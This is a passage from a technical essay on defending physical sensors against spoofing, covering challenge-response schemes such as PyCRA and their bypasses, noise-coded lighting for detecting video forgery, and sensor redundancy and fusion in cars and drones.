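The signature also reveals data injected on the wiring between sensor and processor, which is why Apple signs where it does. A bank could stop virtual cameras by accepting only signed video. An attacker would then have to film a screen with a genuine phone, which takes more work per attempt and gives the bank something physical to look for, though it would still need a recapture check. In the lower five rows, the number is already wrong when the sensor produces it.

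### Challenge and response

Active sensors, such as lidar, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders, send out a signal and measure what comes back, so they can test their surroundings before they report. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) uses this ability in a scheme called PyCRA. Its main example is a car's wheel-speed sensor, which creates a magnetic field and detects how the teeth of a passing gear disturb it. In a simulation, a car braking on ice skidded off the road after an attacker made one wheel seem slower than it was.

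PyCRA switches the sensor's own signal off for a few milliseconds at random moments. If A(t) is the normal signal, the sensor sends

B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

where u(t) is normally 1 and drops to 0 during a challenge. A gear can't produce a signal by itself, so the sensor should then receive nothing. Anything it does receive comes from an attacker.

An attacker who notices the silence will stop too, but no transmitter stops instantly. In the paper's example, the attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own signal fades about 15 times more slowly, which could hide the attack. PyCRA therefore predicts this fading with a mathematical model of the sensor, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and raises an alarm if the average squared remainder is too large.

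When the silence ends, the sensor can resume at reduced strength, which makes its signal harder for the attacker to distinguish from background noise. At half strength, the attacker needs four times as long to detect the signal's return with the same confidence. An attacker who resumes too early transmits during the silence, which exposes the attack. If the attacker makes this mistake in 1% of challenges, a sensor that issues ten challenges a second has a 95% chance of exposing the attack within half a minute, using the same formula as in the audits of AI providers.

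A digital sensor, however, reads its input only at intervals. An attacker with faster equipment can notice that the sensor has stopped emitting and stop too before its next reading. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) applied PyCRA's method to a medical device that counts drops, then bypassed the defence completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no robust, general defence for active sensors existed at the time. A sensor that reads faster would make the attack more expensive, but the attacker can buy faster equipment too.

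Random signals still help when they are hard to imitate. In 2024 Sato and colleagues examined nine lidars and found that some newer models vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. A false echo then has to match a pulse that the attacker couldn't predict. These defences don't detect a cardboard car, because it reflects the lidar's own pulses. PyCRA assumes that the object being measured is genuine. It also can't protect an ordinary camera or microphone, which emits no signal.

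### Coding the light in a room

A camera can't send out a challenge, but the owner of a room can put one in the lamps. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, developed a system at Cornell University that makes a lamp flicker very slightly in a secret, random-looking pattern. Anyone who films in the room records the pattern, with any camera and without knowing it. For one pixel of a video,

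y(t) = (l + c(t)) · r + n(t)

where l is the lamp's normal brightness, c(t) is the secret code, r is how much of the lamp's light reaches the camera from that spot, and n(t) is noise. Someone who knows the code can estimate r by multiplying each frame by the code's value at that moment and adding up:

r ≈ Σ c(t) · y(t) / Σ c(t)²

Everything unrelated to the code tends to cancel out over many frames. Suppose the code changes a pixel by one brightness level and the noise is about two levels. Nobody could find the code in a single frame, but over 300 frames, or ten seconds of video, the noise in the estimate falls to about 0.12 levels and the code stands out.

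Repeating this for every pixel produces a picture of the room as if only the coded lamp were on. An object added later usually appears black in this picture, because it never reflected the lamp's light. It also casts no shadow. The code also reveals cuts, because each moment has its own stretch of the pattern. In a staged television interview, the researchers replaced an answer with one from an earlier sound check, and the code showed that the replacement was recorded before the question.

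The team tested the system in nine real scenes. One was a public event where more than 100 people did not notice the flicker. The lamp cost less than $50, although its circuits needed a small modification. In bright sunlight, the normal way of matching a video to the code failed, so the team had to rely on shaded areas, where the lamp's light was easier to detect. Fast movement and heavy compression also weaken the results.

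Coded light could help detect recapture. A fake video played on a television in another building would contain no code, and a replayed recording from the protected room would contain an old one, which wouldn't match the signed time. The method needs a stretch of video, so it can't check a single photograph. It also needs someone to control the lighting, which is much easier at a press conference than at a street protest. Whoever stores the codes must also be trusted, and Michael and colleagues leave open how to manage access to the codes.

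Edits that only lighten or darken a surface are especially hard to catch, because the code becomes stronger or weaker along with the picture. The result looks like a room where that surface was a different colour. In principle, a forger could alter the words on a placard this way.

*RollingEvidence* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the challenge into the video while the camera is recording. Most digital cameras read an image row by row, so a rapid change in light appears as stripes. *RollingEvidence* uses these stripes as probes that a verifier can look for later.

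### The value of a second sensor

Machines that can't control the lighting can compare sensors. If a car's satellite receiver reports that it is moving at 50 km/h and its wheels report that it is standing still, something is wrong. Suppose each of two sensors is fooled 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are fooled at once

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as fog or a flaw in a shared chip. The shared failures happen 0.1% of the time, and the rest still coincide by chance:

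0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

That is about 0.11%, or eleven times as often. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness reduces the figure only to about 0.10%, so a designer would gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding another sensor.

Comparing sensors also produces disagreements. If the sensors fail independently, exactly one of the two is fooled 1.98% of the time. The car can then detect that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. A third sensor can break the tie by majority vote, and for a car without one, slowing down may be the safest response.

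These calculations describe accidents better than attacks, because an attacker chooses when to act and can target both sensors. Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries*, studied systems that decide whether two devices are in the same place by comparing their surroundings. They found it feasible to manipulate and steadily control the readings of different acoustic and environmental sensors, including several at once. The filter that defeated Scoop manipulated both a camera and a depth sensor. The 0.01% figure would not apply to such an attack, because the attacker makes both sensors fail together.

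Sensors that use different kinds of light are less likely to fail together by accident, but an attacker can show each one something different. The dual-pixel defence takes both views from one sensor, which makes it hard to show each view something different, but a fault in that sensor affects both.

### When the measurement is another model's guess

A second reading adds little if software derived it from the first. Many sensor modules fill gaps, smooth noise and combine readings from several sensors before passing their data on. A generative zoom does something similar to a photograph, but a person viewing it may see a label. A robot's navigation software receives a table of distances and normally treats each one as a measurement.

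The clearest evidence comes from Ishizue and colleagues' attack on Scoop. In some tests, they placed real objects in front of the depth sensor and a generated portrait in front of the camera. The outlines of people and microphones in the resulting depth map differed from those of the real objects. They attribute this to sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors. The portrait had apparently altered the depth map meant to reveal the fake, and Scoop found no mismatch.

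Software appears to calculate most of the values in such a map. In 2021 Luetzenburg and colleagues described the lidar in the iPhone 12 Pro as projecting 576 points of light. Scoop recorded depth maps of 768 by 432 values, or 331,776 in all, from an iPhone 14 Pro. If the newer phone projects the same number of points, a single flash measures one value in 576 and software supplies the rest. Liu and colleagues call this map the ground truth. That is reasonable for a large flat television, because filling in the gaps between points on a flat surface gives a flat surface. It is less reasonable for a drone in a cluttered room. If 24 points span three metres, they are 12.5 centimetres apart, and a cable hanging between two of them may not appear in the data.

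Predictions over time raise the same problem. A satellite receiver in a tunnel may keep reporting positions by extrapolating from the car's last known speed. Similarly, when PyCRA detects an attack, it can work out which part of the signal is false and estimate the true wheel speed from the rest. Both methods are sensible, but their outputs are estimates.

Nobody appears to have published a case of a vehicle or robot having an accident because it treated a predicted frame or a filled-in distance as a measurement. There also seems to be no survey of how often sensor modules contain generative models. Makers rarely publish their modules' internal software, so an outsider would have to test the modules, for instance by hanging thin cables in front of a depth sensor and counting how many it misses.

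Signing doesn't solve this, and it could make it worse if the module signs after filling the gaps, because its guesses would then carry a hardware signature. Satellite receivers offer a better model. Their standard data format includes a quality field with one value for estimated positions and another, which earlier researchers included in their signed GPS records, for simulated positions. A depth sensor could likewise sign a flag showing whether each value was measured or filled in. One bit for each of the 331,776 values takes about 41 kilobytes before compression, compared with the 648 kilobytes that Scoop already adds to each iPhone photograph. The drone's software could then treat unmeasured space as unknown and slow down before flying into it.
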